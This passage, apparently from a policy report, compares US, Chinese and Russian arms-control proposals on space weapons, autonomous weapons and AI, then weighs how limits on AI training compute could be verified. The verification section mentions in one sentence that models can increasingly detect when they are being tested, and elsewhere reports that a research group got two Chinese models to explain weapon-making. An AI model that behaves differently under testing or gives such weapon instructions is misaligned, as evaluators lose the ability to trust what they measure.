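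The ban on orbital weapons would also have been hard to check, because repair satellites can double as weapons. The draft left verification to a possible later protocol. Its sponsors wanted to negotiate the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where every member has a veto, so Russia, China or the United States could have blocked any inspections it disliked.

The United States made its proposal in April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other states to do the same. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its old satellites, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter from the debris. But the United States had destroyed satellites of its own in 1985 and in February 2008, the second time little more than a week after Russia and China presented their draft. It said the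 fuel on the second satellite was a danger to people on the ground. It destroyed that satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor of a type that American warships carry, so it could later give up the tests and keep much of the capability.

The American pledge does not cover possessing or using such missiles, jamming satellites, or placing weapons in orbit. China and Russia criticised these gaps, which are roughly the reverse of the gaps in their own draft. But the pledge is easy to check, because many countries can track the debris from a destructive test. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India, which had carried out its own test in 2019, abstained.

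Both proposals favoured their sponsors and looked like ordinary bargaining, but Russia's later conduct raises doubts about its sincerity. American officials accused it in 2020 of testing a weapon from a satellite, and in 2024 of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that restated the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, arguing that the resolution should have covered every kind of weapon in space. Russia denies the accusations. If they are true, it was promoting a treaty against weapons it was building, and the treaty's terms would have made those weapons hard to find.

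### China's ban on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a meeting in Geneva in April 2018, China called for a short protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development or production.

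China's definition narrowed the ban much further. A weapon would have to:

- be lethal;
- operate without human control throughout its task;
- be impossible to stop once started;
- kill regardless of the conditions or the target;
- learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

China's proposed ban had almost no depth, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use the word. It covered only weapons with all five features, which would be as dangerous to their owner as to the enemy, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The ban would not have covered weapons that armies want, such as a drone that searches an area, recognises a tank and attacks it, because an operator can still recall the drone.

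The Chinese ban would have left American drones as free as Chinese ones, so it would be misleading to call it lopsided, although China got credit for supporting a ban. China may also have meant it as an opening offer, since a narrow ban had a better chance of unanimous support. In 2022 it suggested prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, a division that many other governments favour. However, it still defined the weapons it would prohibit by essentially the same five features.

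Votes in the General Assembly give some idea of how much the major powers want any rule. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly called the matter urgent and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. China's abstention on such a mild text makes it harder to believe that China badly wanted a ban five years earlier. In November 2025 more than 150 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

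### How a veto weakened the Geneva mandate

General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the Geneva convention, which could produce a binding protocol, works by consensus. CIGI notes that the convention's expert group had agreed on little apart from 11 guiding principles in 2019. Before the convention's review conference in December 2021, the United States rejected a treaty and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russia and India also opposed a treaty. A few months later, Russia blocked the agenda of the expert group's next meeting.

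The next review conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed over five days. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. The wording then went through several versions:

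| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and what it will contain. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Because the next step must also be agreed "by consensus", any party can block it.

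Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but his evidence against Russia is more specific. Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night. He accuses the United States more generally of helping to weaken the text that week and in September. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it also helped Russia, because a delegate who can't make concessions leaves the others to make them. The majority made one concession after another overnight and did not get a mandate to negotiate in return.

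The veto let Russia and the United States stop the other states from using this convention to make a rule without them. Neither needed a veto to avoid being bound, since a treaty binds only the states that join it, but such a rule could have embarrassed states outside the treaty and influenced their allies. There is a respectable case for requiring consensus, because a treaty without the main military powers would cover few of the weapons that matter. That case would be more persuasive if the states that block a text offered one they could accept, but Russia reportedly objected to negotiating at all.

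The majority of states can still negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Wan and colleagues observe that the states most active in developing these weapons are the ones blocking a treaty there, and recommend the approach behind the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In 2007, supporters of that ban moved their negotiations outside the convention, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the ban, and they probably wouldn't sign an autonomous weapons treaty made this way either, at least at first.

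### The American declaration on military AI

The United States has preferred voluntary rules. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most American allies but not Russia or China.

The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any type of weapon. It asks armed forces to review AI systems for legality, test them throughout their working lives, train their users, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Much of this resembled rules that the Pentagon had imposed on autonomous weapons since 2012, so the United States was asking others to adopt practices it already had. This is evidence that the United States was sincere, but it also meant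 that the country had to change little to follow the declaration. American diplomats could cite the declaration to argue that a treaty was unnecessary.

The original version said that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the one provision that applied far more to the United States than to most of the other signatories, few of which have nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 left it out.

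Outsiders can't tell whether a government follows the declaration, because armies keep their tests secret. CIGI also reports criticism that the declaration doesn't define "responsible AI". Each government can supply its own definition, though the United States has some influence over the term's meaning because it organises the meetings of endorsing states. None of this disadvantages China. An army that ignored the declaration would save some time on testing, though its weapons might be less reliable.

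### China's action plan and new organisation

China has proposed rules and institutions for civilian AI. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which favours open-source models, common standards, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. The plan sets no limit on how powerful a model may be. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

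On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined within weeks. Xinhua reported on 9 November that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement. China was still working to get the organisation running.

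WAICO's membership is broad but leaves out most of China's rivals. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, names 37 members. It lists 16 in Asia, including Russia, and 13 in Africa. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States or any European Union country.

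China's advantage is the technology and training it can offer these countries. Its companies charge less than American firms and release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's models and diplomacy support each other, since few governments would follow its lead on rules if its technology were poor. China has also promised about 5,000 training places through regional groups. Officials who train on Chinese systems may come to treat Chinese practice as normal, and their governments may then buy Chinese technology.

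Chinese officials have been fairly open about the commercial side. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese official language, quotes an expert commentary published with a safety framework from China's internet regulator. The commentary says the framework will help "gain international trust" and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but it doesn't prove that the concern for safety is false, since exporters everywhere benefit when customers trust their products. The group's tests in late 2025 are more damaging, because it easily got two leading Chinese models to explain how to make dangerous weapons, although China regulates AI heavily. Both models are now old, but the tests suggest that a country can have many AI rules and still neglect a serious hazard.

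China could capture WAICO, meaning that it could control the organization and use it to serve Chinese interests. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China provides much of what members hope to receive. SESEC says that a council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Even if every member has an equal say on the council, a government that relies on Chinese models and training might hesitate to oppose China.

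Specialists disagree about how much WAICO will matter. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 says that it will help China make state control of information look normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks it mostly brings together projects that China already had with individual countries. She expects it to do more to help China find partners and gather support for its positions at the UN than to write rules. She also thinks it could do some good if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models.

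WAICO's members have their own reasons for joining. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". WAICO offers poor countries training and access to technology, while they get little from an American declaration on how to test military AI. Blablová adds that China may look like the more predictable partner when American rules on access to AI models change so quickly.

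China's support for sharing will be easier to judge as its own models improve. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, says that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. If China closed its models once they led the world, its earlier support for openness would look like a tactic for catching up.

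### Technical standards

Technical standards determine much of what a safety rule means in practice. A law may require companies to test a model "adequately", and a standard then specifies the tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish many of the most widely used standards. These are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations for goods on suitable international standards. A company whose products already meet a new standard saves money, while its competitors may have to redesign theirs.

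Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that China filed 505 proposals with the two bodies in 2025. Many, but not all, concerned AI or the internet. Chinese organisations also tried to lead work on 285 international standards, many more than the year before. The figures come from the Chinese government, which has reason to present them as an achievement.

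A country can file many proposals and set few standards. Each country has one vote in an ISO committee, and a new project needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, as well as several countries willing to supply experts. If one country files 500 proposals and 50 become standards, it has had less influence than a country that files 100 and succeeds with 60. Influence also depends on which standards companies actually use. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves note a debate over whether China's prominence reflects real skill or an effort to maximise volume. Settling it would require knowing how many of China's proposals succeeded, how much other countries changed them and whether anyone outside China adopted them.

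Wong and Fedasiuk worry more about standards that spread with equipment. They say Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for over $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys a Chinese data centre may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules too. Under one such rule, developers sample 4,000 items from any collection of training data and reject the whole collection if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which in China includes politically sensitive material. If other countries copied the rule, Chinese models would already comply, but American companies would have to build a separate version, accept the censorship or leave the market.

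This is a plausible way for a rule to favour its author, but most of the harm Wong and Fedasiuk describe is a forecast. They also want the United States to shape the rules to represent American interests, the same motive they find in China. They criticise the Trump administration for treating standards bodies as an obstacle. By staying away, it makes Chinese proposals more likely to pass without American amendments.

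### Self-serving proposals that are still worth accepting

| Proposal | What it would restrict or require | Who had the capability | Can others check? | Who shapes later rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-Chinese space treaty | Weapons in orbit and attacks on satellites, but not ground-launched missiles | The United States wanted orbital interceptors; all three had ground-launched missiles | Hardly | A conference where every member has a veto |
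| American test moratorium | Destructive missile tests only | The United States, Russia, China and India had all tested | Yes, by tracking debris | Each government, for its own pledge |
| China's 2018 ban on autonomous weapons | Use of weapons with five extreme features | Probably nobody | Barely | Parties to the Geneva convention, by consensus |
| American declaration on military AI | Testing, training and oversight | The United States already had similar procedures | No | Endorsing states, at meetings the United States organises |
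| China's action plan and WAICO | No firm limits; training, open models and common standards | China supplies much of what members want | There is no limit to check | WAICO's council, in Shanghai |

No sponsor proposed a limit that would clearly have hurt it more than its rivals. That is a weak reason to reject a proposal, as it was with the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The American moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests suited the United States, which had finished its own tests, but it also benefits other countries because debris from such a test can hit anyone's spacecraft, including the Chinese space station. The ban on autonomous weapons proposed in 2018 was fair to everyone because it would have restricted almost nothing.

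Two proposals that each favor a different state can also make a fair bargain when combined. Suppose that Arden and Borland would each gain 5 units from a ban on weapons in orbit, but Arden would give up 6 units and Borland 2. Each would also gain 5 units from a ban on destructive tests, but Arden would give up 1 and Borland 7. The first ban alone would leave Arden 1 unit worse off, and the second alone would leave Borland 2 units worse off, so each rejects the other's proposal. If they accept both, Arden gains a net 3 units and Borland gains 1.

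The bargain fails if Borland can put weapons in orbit without Arden noticing, because Arden would then have given up its own weapons for nothing. A state is therefore more likely to get its rival to take a self-serving proposal seriously by offering a way to check compliance than by denying that it stands to gain.

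## Can limits on AI be checked without exposing secrets?

An offer of verification helps only if the checks work and the inspected country can accept what they reveal. The rule Daley proposes for the United States and China is a simple test of both conditions. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A joint technical office would compare those records with an inventory of chips and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy.

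*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared run happened as described, that it met the rule's standards, that known data centres did nothing large in secret, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the whole system is about as reliable as that check.

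Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, and the choice of limit matters more than most of the verification technology.

### Counting chips

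Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore register each new chip where it is made and track it to a data centre, where they would check a random sample of the registered chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could set up a registry in less than a year.

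Chips already in use are harder to count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced.

A rival could learn from an inventory how much compute a country could divert to a military project, and perhaps where to aim missiles. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. If China holds smuggled American chips, as McGuire says, an honest inventory would also expose them, and Washington could use the list to enforce its export controls. China would then be tempted to omit those chips, which would also be the ones best suited to a secret run.

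A less intrusive method would locate chips remotely by timing how long each one takes to answer signals from servers around the world. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in the chip's place. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought chips that could resist a major intelligence service were at least two years away.

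### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission and without seeing inside them. They are recognisable mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to spot. The chillers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

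Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single open-source analysis, and intelligence services may do better. But the result also depends on nobody trying to hide. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Cold War treaties dealt with this partly by forbidding each side to conceal its weapons from the other's satellites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, count seven such bans, all in treaties between two states.

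How dangerous a hidden site would be depends on the limit it is meant to evade. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed. Ten thousand of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ in a day. Reaching each of the proposed limits would then take this long:

| Hidden cluster | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
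| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 chips | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach the loosest limit, which gives spies and satellites plenty of time to detect the run, but only three days to reach the strictest. A single cluster of all the roughly one million unplaced chips could reach even 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, but it would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

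### Recording what the chips did

Most large clusters would be in known data centres, where the problem is showing that the chips weren't secretly training a forbidden model between other jobs. Inspectors only have to account for enough of the chips' time that whatever is left over would be too short for a violation.

For example, a data centre with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 6.9 million of them. Inspectors who could account for slightly more than half of the month's chip-hours would know that no such run had taken place there. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 95 per cent. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours across data centres and months, because a cheat could spread a run over several of each.

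The owner's logs aren't enough to check limits on AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says self-reporting can't replace outside checks. Engineers are working on three ways to get independent evidence.

One option is to build the recording into the chip. This could give the fullest picture, but American companies design most of the leading chips, and China would have to believe that the chips contained no back door. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design a small security processor together, or that each side supply one and the device lock itself if the processors' results differ. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at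 least one of 1,000 doctored devices. But a thief who needed only one doctored device to smuggle out a model would almost certainly get it past them.

Another method is to attach equipment that copies the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, describes a system in which the data centre seals its records as it runs and inspectors later open a random sample in an isolated room. Sampling limits both the cost of inspection and the secrets exposed. If 1 per cent of the sealed records are false and inspectors can recognise them, opening 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to capture all the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both governments trust, but it doesn't address undeclared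 clusters.

The least intrusive equipment measures electricity, but different jobs can draw similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a state could disguise training as the everyday running of a finished model by accepting, say, a 20 per cent slowdown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings, together with a check on the number format, set only a loose worst-case limit on hidden work. The limit gets tighter if inspectors rerun the declared work on their own machines. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from one type of Nvidia chip, the H200, in a specially equipped laboratory. Checking workloads is much harder in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and an owner determined to deceive.

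Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a cruder method that needs no new chips and no access to code. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Cameras would show whether anyone had changed the cables. The restriction could also prevent honest users from working with images and video.

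### Confirming what a declared run was

A company might declare a small training run and carry out a large one. The best-known test for this is to repeat part of the run somewhere else and see whether the results match. Inspectors would need the program, the training data and copies of the partly trained model, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

In principle, a company's declaration could be checked without either government seeing the material behind it. The company would send the material to a data centre that both governments had secured, and the data centre would report only whether the declaration was true or false. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography may let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without giving up any secrets. The mathematics behind such methods is sound, but their security also depends on the machines that run them.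 Scher and Thiergart worry that any of the many companies that supply parts for a data centre might have planted a weakness. They think it could take years of joint work to build a data centre that both sides trusted. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also says that a workable scheme would need purpose-built hardware and a mutually verified data centre.

Early versions of such checks exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used security features in current chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. This pilot was between a friendly government and a willing company, so it didn't have to withstand a capable attacker. Baker and colleagues, who describe the pilot, expect that such an attacker could break the features it relied on.

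Without such technology, inspectors could read the code themselves. Scher and Thiergart rightly note that access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, but this means an agreement reached soon would be the most intrusive kind.

### Asking for access

When the records don't match, inspectors have to visit the data centre. Inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as possible today, though it takes a lot of staff and can't be continuous. Combining visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception would give much stronger assurance, but isn't yet feasible.

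A visit also reveals the most secrets. According to Daley, an inspector who wanted only to check a threshold might learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do intelligence or military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Inspectors would need to be skilled enough to spot a deception, which would also make them well placed to remember a rival's methods. They would be hard to hire, too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

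They also looked at who carries out inspections under 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, so Daley's joint technical office would be unusual. It might be worth creating because its staff could report a finding without handing over everything they saw, but both governments would wonder whom the staff really worked for.

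Treaties often let a member demand a special inspection of a suspected violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to use this right against a country backed by a great power. They propose that unusual readings from a monitoring network automatically trigger an inspection. This would spare governments having to accuse each other, but every false alarm would send inspectors into a sensitive site needlessly.

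People are the other source of evidence. Whistle-blower schemes, interviews and ordinary spying need no new technology and can uncover any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and 14 years passed before one of its directors defected.

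### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Even perfect monitoring of compute would not show exactly what AI can do, because better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this requirement falls by about a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in under 11 months instead of almost eight years.

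Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year. But each reduction would cover smaller clusters, which satellites can't find, and require more owners to open their records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks. Baker and colleagues don't think any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread.

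A state could also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres of 5,000, each centre using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. If splitting the work made training take 30 per cent longer, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 38 days instead of 29. Google has already trained models across more than one data centre, though it used very fast connections and didn't need to hide. Because runs can be split, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

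A country could also gain capability without training a new model. Some models do better on hard problems when they use more compute on each answer, so a country could get more from a permitted model by running it for longer. It could also copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run them on far fewer chips than training required.

Measuring a model's abilities directly would avoid these problems, but the tools for doing so are weaker. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Daley defends compute as a measure for the near future on the narrower ground that a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished.

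### Three inspections or seven

None of these methods would give certainty, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in the 1963 test-ban talks, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so only an inspection could settle some cases.

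A hypothetical example shows why scientists couldn't settle the choice between those numbers. Suppose instruments record 100 suspicious tremors a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test. They would find at least one secret test in 27 per cent of years with three visits a year, and in 53 per cent with seven. Whether either rate is enough depends on how much harm a few secret tests could do and how much a spy could learn on four more visits.

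Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always describe a cleverer way to cheat, such as setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. The muffling effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a country could dig such a cavity in secret. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

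Daley expects the same argument over AI and thinks it would drive the loop described earlier. Fear of spying limits access, the remaining doubt leads opponents to demand stricter proof, and that proof requires more access. Records of when chips were busy or out of service might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. A government also has to consider what a rival's future systems could learn from the records it hands over today.

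Daley argues this from reasoning alone and gives no case in which better monitoring made an agreement harder to reach. Cold War satellites mostly made agreements easier, because they allowed countries to limit missiles without inspection visits. Satellites didn't need the other side's cooperation, but much of the evidence about AI training would come from the inspected country, which could withhold it. His argument is therefore strongest for logs, reruns and visits, and weakest for chip factories and large buildings.

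Daley proposes to slow the process down in two ways. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to see exactly what leaves the building. Daley admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state. The two countries should also work together to test possible ways of cheating before they negotiate, so that a critic can't produce a new one every time a deal is close. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear testing, but it took them two decades. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related case for independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it is naive to expect verification to take the politics out of technology.

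### What can be checked, and what may never be

| Claim | Can another country check it? |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre holds the chips on its list | Now, with visits and cameras |
| There is no undeclared site with 100,000 chips | Mostly now, but not with certainty if the state hides it well |
| Declared chips took no part in a large training run | Now, if inspectors may read code or restrict connections; otherwise after more research |
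| A declared run was what its owner said, with the code kept secret | After more research, and once both sides trust a shared data centre |
| There is no hidden site with 1,000 chips | Perhaps never |
| A human made the decision to fire | Perhaps never |

Daley's rule is therefore partly enforceable today if the threshold is high and both countries accept intrusive visits. Scher and Thiergart estimated that less intrusive checks would take one to three years using a security processor that technicians could add to existing chips, or two to five years if they had to wait for secure new chips to replace enough of the old ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those negotiators overcame for nuclear weapons. It recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments could quickly fill the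 gaps if they later wanted a stricter agreement.

Some of that preparation has begun outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could do research that both would trust. It covers checks that rely on oversight, technical proof and the underlying infrastructure, and describes these as at different stages of maturity. IFP, an American think tank, wants the official dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures too. Neither the paper nor IFP's proposal binds any government.

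Research is less likely to help verify a promise like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that humans will stay involved in military decisions. Inspectors could not measure anything comparable to the neutrons that identified banned missiles in Fujimoto and Benz's example. The Oxford Martin report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. An army might let a foreign observer confirm that a missile launch requires two officers to turn keys, but a drone's requirement for human approval may be a software setting that its owner can change after the observer leaves. Even an accurate log would record only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had time to question the machine's recommendation.

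## What states have done with the AI commitments made so far

Since 2023 governments have made about a dozen joint commitments on AI, none with inspectors. Anyone judging compliance therefore has to compare the published wording with what the governments were doing at the time. A government breaches a commitment only by doing something it promised not to do or failing to do something it promised. Restricting a rival's access to chips is ordinary competition if no commitment covered chips. A government that declines to sign hasn't breached anything, although its refusal may leave others less safe.

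### The summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on the dangers of advanced AI. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and that they would study the risks together, but they set no limit on any model. Other summits have produced more declarations, including three from a separate series on military AI, known as REAIM, which began in February 2023. The United States and China did not always sign the same ones:

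| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
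| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Whether the United States signed AI declarations depended partly on who was president. The Biden administration signed every declaration issued during its term, while the Trump administration refused two of the first three it was offered. One of those refusals was in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused to sign there, but it complained that the text lacked practical detail and didn't adequately address national security. China signed the Paris declaration, which called for open and inclusive AI and help for poorer countries, all of which China already supported.

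The United States came closest to breaching the Bletchley Declaration. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. This didn't breach the declaration, because it let each country choose its own policies. But it still counts against Dodge and Hochberg, who expect American institutions to hold the country to its AI commitments. No court or agency stopped Trump, and a president can easily cancel a predecessor's order.

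At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 non-binding principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI weapons, testing the weapons and training the people who use them. American forces already had rules on most of these subjects, so the American refusal to sign probably had little to do with the burden of complying. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared binding themselves while Russia and China moved fast.

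China refused to sign the declarations at Seoul and A Coruña. This fits McGuire's account, in which the Chinese government distrusts arms control, better than Dodge and Hochberg's, in which it is eager to sign agreements and cheat on them. Dodge and Hochberg might reply that China had nothing to gain from declarations that restrained nobody.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Emmanuel Macron promoted on 9 November 2026, has even narrower support. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company that skipped a test could say that testing wasn't appropriate. The governments with the most advanced AI industries did not sign,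 nor did Google and Meta.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American accounts of the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, suggest that China used them for another purpose. McGuire complains that China raised export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a "mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

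China's official account of the meeting said that it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. Beijing saw the restrictions themselves as an AI problem between the two countries. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries took part in a supporting role. It suggests that Beijing treated the dialogue rather like earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that would also steady the relationship, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

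The mismatch between the delegations was also smaller than it sounds. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American side. Regardless of which experts came with them, both held policy jobs, as did the Chinese foreign ministry officials they met.

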